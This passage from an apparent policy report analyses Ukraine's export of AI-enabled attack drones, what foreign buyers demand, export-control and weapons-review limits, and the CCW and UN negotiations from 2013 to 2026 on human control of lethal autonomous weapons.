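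### What comes with the drone

A drone with AI is sold with a control station and software whose settings limit what the drone may do alone. The software may include a target-recognition model, trained on labelled images to recognize objects such as trucks and tanks. If the seller delivers the model without the images, the buyer has no easy way to find out what it was trained on. A model trained on Russian army trucks might be dangerous in a country where farmers and aid agencies drive the same makes.

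Buyers also pay for instructors and tactics. Ukraine offers other governments long-term agreements, which it calls Drone Deals, that can include combat expertise, training programmes, air defence and joint production, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Drone Deal*. In early July 2026 the first agreements did not yet cover drone deliveries. Kyiv was selling radar coverage, sensor networks, ground stations and four years' experience of shooting down Shaheds, the trade site DroneXL (2026) reported.

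Suppose a Ukrainian instructor teaches a foreign crew to let the software take over two kilometres from the target, because Russian jamming is strongest near the target. The crew may keep doing this against an enemy without jammers. Their army would then have acquired a working habit of the kind Bode and Huelss call a procedural norm, without anyone there deciding to adopt it.

Customers can sometimes choose whether a weapon needs human approval to fire. The South Korean company DoDAAM sells a gun turret, the Super aEgis II, whose first version could find a target and fire by itself. In 2015 a DoDAAM engineer told the BBC that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake. The company changed the system so that an operator has to enter a password and then give the command to fire. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar therefore got turrets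 that require human approval, though another customer could presumably have ordered one without that requirement. With STM's Kargu, the operator chooses between the two advertised modes.

### How Ukraine opened its exports

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine almost stopped exporting arms because its own forces needed them. Manufacturers objected that they could make more than Kyiv could afford to buy. The state caps their profit on drones at 25% of production costs, which leaves them little to invest, and foreign customers pay far more. In June 2026 a Ukrainian unit contracted to buy small attack drones for about $513 each, while the Pentagon had set a price of $4,500 for drones with similar key specifications, according to Laichter (2026), *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*.

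In the autumn of 2025, President Zelensky announced the first partial lifting of export restrictions, for weapons in surplus. A government-backed technology cluster named four classes as ready for export: naval drones, ground robots, gun turrets and drone navigation software. Gosselin-Malo (2025) reported in *Ukraine-made drones, navigation software primed for first exports* that the software suppliers included NORDA Dynamics, the terminal guidance company.

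The commission that approves arms exports resumed work in February 2026. Before it decides on an application, the defence and foreign ministries, two intelligence agencies and the security service must all agree. On 1 July the government created a fast track that let the export control service issue a permit without the commission if the same bodies agreed and the weapon was not on a list of critical items. After three months the service had issued no fast-track permits, according to the news site LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026).

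The government had not finished the list of critical weapons or the list of eligible countries, so companies could not tell what they could sell or to whom. It had also set charges of 20% on finished products and 30% on components. An industry association gave Laichter the example of a sensor that costs $120 to make in Ukraine and competes with a Chinese one selling for $150. If the Ukrainian maker matched the Chinese price, the 30% charge would leave it with $105, less than the sensor cost to make. In mid-November officials were still rewriting the procedure.

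Meanwhile, under the ordinary procedure, the commission had considered more than 550 applications by 19 November and approved over 92% of them, according to the National Security and Defense Council. Very few approvals were for complete weapons. In mid-October, when the commission had considered over 450 applications, the council counted just over 20 approvals for finished products, about one in twenty of the total. The news agency Ukrinform reported that 18 companies held such permits. The other approvals presumably covered components, technology and samples, though the council did not break them down.

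### From announcements to contracts

Announcements about Ukrainian drones have run well ahead of sales. In August 2025 Zelensky said Ukraine had proposed a $50 billion, five-year drone deal to the United States, according to the defence site SOFX. In July 2026 the two governments signed a statement of intent that opened the way for Ukrainian drones to be tested in the United States, according to Raufoglu's *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation*. In late September the full agreement was ready but still unsigned, according to CBS News' *Ukraine ready to sign landmark drone defense deal with U.S., sources say*.

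| Stage | Example | What the parties had agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | $50 billion of drones for the United States, August 2025 | Nothing |
| Declaration | The Netherlands, April 2026 | To start work on a Drone Deal |
| Statement of intent | The United States, July 2026 | A framework that allows tests |
| Signed Drone Deal | Nine by 7 July 2026 | Long-term cooperation, with later contracts for purchases |
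| Permit for finished weapons | Just over 20 by mid-October 2026 | A particular sale, since makers need a contract before they apply |

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the first to sign Drone Deals. Azerbaijan, Latvia and Lithuania followed, and three more agreements were signed on 7 July, when about 20 other countries were negotiating, according to the President of Ukraine (2026). By November Ukrainian companies were carrying out contracts under the deals, but the council's account does not include quantities. The permits are therefore the best public measure of actual sales, and they suggest that the market has only just begun.

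Joint production abroad is growing too, but so far mainly for Ukraine's own use. In November 2026 Britain agreed to fund production in the United Kingdom of Ukrainian medium- and long-range attack drones for Ukraine's forces, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Deep-Strike Drones to Be Manufactured in the UK* (2026). Everything that partners' factories make with Ukrainian technology under the Build with Ukraine programme goes to Ukraine, while Drone Deals let partners buy weapons for themselves. EEAS's *EU launches Ukraine defence industrial partnership, Drone Deal and disburses €1 billion* describes the joint ventures and technology transfer in a European Union agreement as a way to strengthen Europe's own defences as well. Once a British or Polish company can build the drones and update the software, Ukraine will have less say over how anyone uses them.

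### Israel, Turkey, China and Russia

Israel sold autonomous weapons long before the wars of the 2020s. China, India, South Korea and Turkey all bought the radar-hunting Harpy, although it had little combat record. Its better-known successor, the Harop, can also home in on radars, but it gives users more control because its camera lets an operator choose a target and call off the attack. India reportedly paid about $100 million for ten Harops around 2009, and Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in 2016.

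Azerbaijan was already one of Israel's best customers by the time of the 2020 war. Israel supplied 69% of its major arms imports between 2016 and 2020, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Videos of the war then advertised the weapons to other countries. In 2021 India ordered more than 100 SkyStrikers, an Israeli loitering munition, for assembly in Bengaluru, and the US Marine Corps chose the Israeli-designed Hero-120. Morocco reportedly bought Harops for about $22 million in the same period.

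Israel's defence ministry said that drones made up 9% of the country's $11.3 billion of arms exports in 2021 and 25% of $12.5 billion in 2022, a rise from about $1 billion to $3.1 billion. But the figures include surveillance drones, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had set off a rush to rearm. India had reasons to order more loitering munitions without the example of Azerbaijan, since it had bought them for years and had fought a deadly border clash with China in 2020.

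Turkey's defence exports, counting all types of weapon, grew from about $2.3 billion in 2020 to $7.1 billion in 2024. STM has announced several export contracts for the Kargu since 2021, mostly without naming the buyers. It is therefore hard to tell whether they bought it because of the disputed reports from Libya, despite them, or without giving them much thought.

Chinese companies have offered autonomous weapons without a war of their own to test them in. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, accused Chinese manufacturers of selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, including in lethal strikes. One maker, Ziyan, had reportedly sold its armed Blowfish helicopter drone to the United Arab Emirates. The drone may have been less capable than advertised, but the advertising shows that sellers already thought autonomy would attract customers before the wars of the 2020s.

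A long war can demonstrate a weapon to foreign buyers while leaving its maker with little to export. Russia has used the Lancet, a loitering munition, on a large scale in Ukraine and has shown an export version at arms fairs. But Russian exports of all major arms fell by 64% between 2015–19 and 2020–24, according to SIPRI, partly because Russia needed the weapons itself and partly because buyers feared American sanctions.

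### What buyers ask for

SIPRI's database lists the types and numbers of weapons that countries transfer, but not whether an autonomous mode is switched on, so it cannot show whether buyers want autonomy. Tenders give better evidence, and the Pentagon has published detailed ones for its Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion contest to buy cheap attack drones. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) specified two types for the second phase. One had to strike at up to 20 kilometres with a warhead of at least two kilograms, and the other had to fight inside buildings and trenches.

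To enter the qualifying round, a drone had to fly safely, carry a training warhead with a safety device, meet strict rules on the origin of its parts, and have a wireless command link. None of these requirements concerned autonomy, and the command-link rule would have excluded the version of the Russian Molniya that flies without an antenna. In the final event, soldiers flew the drones after about three days of training from the companies. The Pentagon was mainly buying range, explosive power, a low price and a supply chain it trusted.

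The same tender required drones to keep working when an enemy jams radio and satellite navigation signals. Software that finishes the attack is often the lightest way to meet that demand. The next tender, in July 2026, was for reusable drones that drop bombs, with enemy soldiers among the possible targets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adds ‘bombers’ to Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that this tender listed automated target recognition and autonomous behaviour as desirable, and stated that advanced systems should outperform drones that need continuous piloting.

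Buyers who ask for a drone that survives jamming may therefore get autonomy without asking for it. The turret's customers, by contrast, asked for less autonomy than the maker offered. They were guarding air bases and similar sites in peacetime, where jamming was not a worry and a wrong shot would probably have hit one of their own people. Buyers' demands seem to depend more on the conditions they expect to fight in than on a preference for autonomy, though this evidence covers only one turret and one country's tenders.

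Combat experience clearly makes a manufacturer more attractive to buyers. The Pentagon told Greenberg (2026), in *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies force Pentagon to slow*, that Ukrainian companies had the most battlefield-tested small drones in the world. About half of the 17 companies invited to the Pentagon's bomber round were Ukrainian. To take part, they had to register a company in the United States, and export controls, shipping and visas delayed them. One entrant, Stellarion, still advanced even though its drones landed in Detroit on the morning it needed them and its American rivals had had weeks to fit warheads. In October the Pentagon postponed the bomber round until November, largely to help the Ukrainian companies.

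The Gulf states had a different reason to buy, since Iran has attacked the region with drones like those that Russia fires at Ukraine. They seem to want air defence from Ukraine more than anything else. Sales of one-click interceptors would spread automation without much loss of human control over who gets killed.

### Licences, end-use terms and weapons reviews

Governments have stopped some exports. In 2005 the United States pressed Israel not to return Harpy drones that China had sent back for work, and Israel then tightened its export law. In 2017 Israel suspended a company's licence to sell the Orbiter 1K, a loitering munition, to Azerbaijan after reports that the company's staff had been asked to demonstrate it on an Armenian position. Azerbaijan still had the Orbiter 1K in the 2020 war. The United States was worried about Chinese power, and the Israeli case was about a company taking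 part in a foreign conflict. Neither dispute was about whether the weapon needed human approval.

Ukrainian officials similarly ask companies that want to transfer technology who the end user will be, how many weapons will be made and where they will go. Davyd Aloian, who heads the export commission, told Forbes that Ukraine wants to prevent products based on its technology from being used against it, according to the council. An export licence could also require the buyer to have a person approve every attack, which would extend Ukraine's official rule to its customers. Officials haven't described such a condition in their public accounts of the system.

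Even a well-written export condition is difficult to enforce. In March 1999 Ukraine sold 68 tonnes of weapons to Burkina Faso, whose government had certified that it would keep them. UN investigators found that the weapons soon went on to Liberia and some reached rebels in Sierra Leone. The investigators could trace crates and cargo flights, but turning on an autonomous mode leaves no such trail. It would work better for the maker to leave the mode out of the export version or require a code to unlock it, as the locks introduced under Kennedy did for nuclear bombs. A buyer with good engineers could eventually replace the software, but many buyers will depend on the maker for updates whenever their enemy changes its camouflage or vehicles.

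Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also obliges buyers that have joined the agreement to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it, even if another country made it. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have joined, but India, Turkey, Israel and Azerbaijan have not. The United States hasn't joined either, though it reviews its weapons anyway. A later software update can make a review out of date by giving an approved drone the ability to pick its own targets. Reviews would restrain exports more if buyers repeated them after every major update.

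### Factories without a war

The strongest reason to expect exports to spread autonomy is that a ceasefire would leave drone makers with too few orders. Russia and Ukraine each planned to make seven million small drones in 2026, according to Greenberg. The Pentagon's contest initially aimed for 340,000 in total, about 18 days of Ukraine's planned output. If Ukraine's army halved its orders, no likely foreign customer could make up the difference, and companies would compete hard for the available customers.

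Exports could weaken human control after the war even if nobody has changed their mind about it. Companies would sell terminal guidance because it is what they have, including to armies that have never faced jamming. Kyiv would also have a reason to help, since it plans to put part of the export revenue into a special fund for its forces. The war currently limits exports because the front needs the weapons on Ukraine's critical list. A ceasefire would reduce demand at home and remove the best reason for refusing export permits.

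Ukraine has been through something like this before. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine inherited a large share of its arms industry and huge stocks of weapons, but the Ukrainian army could afford few of them. Ukraine became one of the world's ten largest arms exporters and was still among them in 2009–13, by SIPRI's count. Some of the weapons went to countries at war, and some, like the shipment to Burkina Faso, ended up in places where nobody in Kyiv had officially agreed to send them.

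But wartime capacity can also disappear. American factories built about 14,000 aircraft in 1918 and fewer than 300 in 1922, because the government cancelled its orders and sold off its surplus. Many of Ukraine's small drones are assembled by hand in workshops, which are cheaper to close than a shipyard. Potential customers also want to build their own drones, as the joint ventures show. Most of the seven million drones still need a pilot to choose the target. Large numbers of cheap piloted drones would be a serious problem, but a different one from a loss of human control.

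A drone company that shuts its assembly line can still license its guidance module and recognition models to a factory in another country, at almost no cost per copy. If companies do this, the number of drones that Ukraine exports after the war will be a poor guide to how much autonomy it has exported. Researchers would learn more from software licences and from the instructions in buyers' training manuals for what a crew does after marking a target.

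## The treaty talks and the stated norm, 2013 to 2026

A government can buy drones that pick their own targets and still tell the United Nations that people must stay in control of weapons. This stated norm is easier to track than the habits of drone crews, because diplomats have discussed it in Geneva almost every year since 2014. If war weakens the norm as well as military practice, governments' promises should have become vaguer after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

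### Before the invasion

In 2013 the members of the CCW told their chairperson to hold a meeting of experts to discuss questions raised by what they called lethal autonomous weapons systems. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, these meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The treaty's 2016 review conference then created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member.

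In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drawn up. Under these principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines, and people and machines may interact in various ways at various stages of a weapon's life. None of the eleven requires a person to control an attack. An army that tested its software and trained its officers could satisfy them all and still release a drone that nobody could recall.

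The next review conference ended on 17 December 2021, ten weeks before the invasion. It adopted no binding controls, although many governments wanted them (Klare 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from Russia and the United States. The governments that did most to prevent a treaty in 2026 were therefore already doing so in 2021, so the full-scale war cannot be their original reason.

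### The experts' wording on control

The experts' language became stronger during the first years of the war. In May 2023 they agreed that compliance with the laws of war required control over these weapons, though they did not say whose control. They also agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation.

That November the members gave the group a new task, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). "Instrument" could mean a treaty or a voluntary code. The Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it after each round of talks, so diplomats called it the rolling text. By late 2024 it referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

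The phrase was a compromise between supporters of a treaty, who wanted "control", and the United States, which had long preferred "judgment". In a 2018 paper to the group, the United States argued that what matters is whether a machine carries out its commander's intention. A homing missile may do that better than an unguided shell, although nobody steers either after firing. But "context-appropriate" lets each army decide how much control its circumstances allow, so an army could cite jamming as a reason for less control.

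The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) includes the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". It characterises an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Including combinations is sensible, since one drone may search and another attack. Listing all three verbs is less helpful, because the wording might exclude a drone that selects and attacks trucks from a list of those already identified by separate software. The ICRC's definition would cover that drone.

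More governments accepted the draft over time. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to use it as the basis for negotiations. A year later there were over 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors government positions. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign coalition, counts 66 of the CCW's 128 members among them.

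In den Bosch told a United Nations preparatory meeting that his group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down". Both accounts are probably right, because a group that needs consensus usually gets a report adopted by removing whatever the last objectors will not accept.

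### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly does not need consensus to adopt resolutions. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but they show governments' positions. The figures below come from the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament questions before the full Assembly does.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
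| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the draft "with a view to future negotiations" | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" | Against |

The number of supporters has barely changed, but they have voted for a stronger request each year. The United States changed its vote after Donald Trump returned to office. On 29 October 2026 it voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. China and Ukraine did not vote against.

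Voting for a resolution commits a government to little, and this one again avoided the word "treaty". During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The resolution received 163 votes in favor, though some came from states that do not belong to the CCW.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol, meaning a binding addition to the CCW, in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days instead, split evenly between 2027 and 2028.

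The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*, had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak. Once the talks began, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within one year.

The most detailed account of what happened next is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the final bargaining took place behind closed doors. His sequence runs as follows:

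| When | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
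| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Reuters saw a draft on the Friday and quoted it as saying that states should "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures" (*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, The Straits Times, 2026). That wording fits that stage of Løvold's account. Nobody seems to have known what a framework protocol would be, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached.

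Accounts differ on who was responsible for the weakening. Løvold reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, but he also attributes the result to the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, attributes the weakening to Russia and lists the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that campaigners blamed mainly Russia. The simplest explanation is that Russia did most of the objecting in the room and that, because one objection is enough, a government that wanted the same outcome did not need to join in.

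The mandate runs for 2027 and 2028. The group is to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, so governments have put off that decision until they have a text. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

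The word "elaborate" was already in the mandate of December 2021, under which the group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Over five years the verb stayed the same, while its object changed from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" and then to "an instrument". The verb does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted one in 2024. Unlike the Geneva mandate, that resolution specified a convention. The treaty's supporters in Geneva therefore lost more when "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared than when "negotiate" did.

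### What the main military powers want

The United States favours voluntary norms. Løvold describes both Washington and Moscow as preferring open-ended discussions to negotiations, and guidelines to a protocol. But the United States has moved away from voluntary commitments it once supported. It was among about 60 governments that endorsed a non-binding blueprint for military AI in Seoul in 2024. At the following summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, links the gloomier outlook to an American strategy of dominating the field.

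Russia argues that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also opposes binding rules. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but only under its own very narrow definition of them. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A weapon would be unacceptable only if it met several conditions, including that nobody could stop it once it had started.

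The press accounts of the final night quote neither China nor Ukraine. Ukraine's silence is understandable, because its official rule that a person makes the final decision would fit in a treaty but its tests over Crimea might not. It also needs the goodwill of governments on both sides of the argument.

### Is existing law enough?

There is a serious argument behind the appeal to existing law, though campaigners tend to treat it as an excuse. Commanders must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. If an officer cannot do this with a particular drone, launching it is unlawful. Existing law also forbids attacking an ordinary petrol station full of civilians, whether a pilot or a computer steers the drone. A treaty written around the software of 2026 might also outlaw a later weapon that would spare more people.

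The argument is incomplete, however, because the laws of war require someone to make these judgments but don't specify how long before the strike. Most of the dispute over autonomy is about that interval. Governments could at least write down how they read the law, as the United States and several allies did in draft articles in 2023. If the law is as clear as Russia maintains, Russia should have little to lose by writing it down. It could reasonably fear that new rules would be added during drafting, but under the consensus rule it could block those too.

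Landmines offer a rough test of whether general rules are enough. The laws of war prohibited indiscriminate attacks long before 1997, but armies kept laying mines. The specific ban adopted that year removed the need to argue over whether each minefield was lawful.

### The Trump and Xi statements

In the same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after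 the talks contained that agreement.

Unlike the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, the two leaders' reported statement has no agreed text, so it is unclear whether "military decisions" means each attack or the decision to go to war. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since it would describe the young lieutenant who approved the Patriot shot at a British jet in 2003. The leaders may well have meant what they reportedly said, but either could abandon it without contradicting a document.

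### Growing support or a looser word

Support for a rule may be growing while practice moves away from it. The number of countries ready to negotiate on the draft rose from 42 to over 70 in a year when Russia and Ukraine were both testing drones that choose targets. Polls also suggest public support, though they are weaker evidence. Løvold cites a 2026 survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, commissioned the survey, and people can favour controlling a weapon while wanting their own army to have it. An earlier Ipsos survey in 28 countries found 61% opposed to autonomous weapons, but it predates the invasion, so it cannot show how the war affected opinion.

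On a less cheerful reading, governments have stretched the word "control" to fit whatever their armies do. The 2013 demand for meaningful human control over individual attacks became "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the experts' draft. Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and Bessent's version require less. The test near Chasiv Yar, where drones were instructed to hit everything, would probably fail all of these standards. The Russian drone without an antenna might pass if its makers argued that jamming made a radio link inappropriate.

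Both readings are partly right, but they apply to different governments. Support has grown mainly among countries that neither build these weapons in quantity nor expect to need them soon. The vague wording suits the countries that do, and much of it is older than the war. The Pentagon was already using "appropriate" in 2012, and the 2019 principles were looser than the experts' text of 2023. The clearest weakening during the war is the United States' shift from supporting the UN resolutions to voting against them. That shift followed a change of president and a policy of competing with China, so the war in Ukraine is at most a small part of the cause.

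This result complicates the ratchet hypothesis. Most governments' stated support for human control grew in wartime, at least until the cuts of September 2026, while human control in practice weakened. A retained share calculated from stated norms alone would miss that weakening.

### Routes outside the CCW

Campaigners had wanted to move the talks out of the CCW since at least 2021, and the November result gave them another reason. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, mentions joint statements by Latin American and African governments and the greater flexibility of the General Assembly. The Assembly can adopt treaties as well as apply moral pressure. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within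 days by 154 votes to 3.

Governments can also negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada did over landmines. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After the November 2006 CCW review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate on them, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and 107 countries adopted a ban in May 2008.

A breakaway treaty could contain real prohibitions because its opponents would not take part in the negotiations, but their absence would also weaken it. Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly refuse to join, and so might the countries that have just left the mine ban, whose withdrawals Swissinfo notes as background to the Geneva talks. Members could still refuse to export the weapons or the software, which matters more for a product sold by licence than it did for mines. Limits on target types, area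 and flight time would also be easier for a frightened government to accept than a complete ban, and might keep more countries in the treaty.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, wanted governments to start work on the new mandate the following Monday. The main argument for staying in the CCW talks is that a text with Russia and the United States in it would be worth more than one without them. But staying could also hold willing states in Geneva until the end of 2028 for a document that one country can veto. Canada made its move on mines five months after the CCW settled for a weak protocol, and Norway made its own move within three months. If a government intends to do the same for autonomous weapons, it is more likely to try in 2027.
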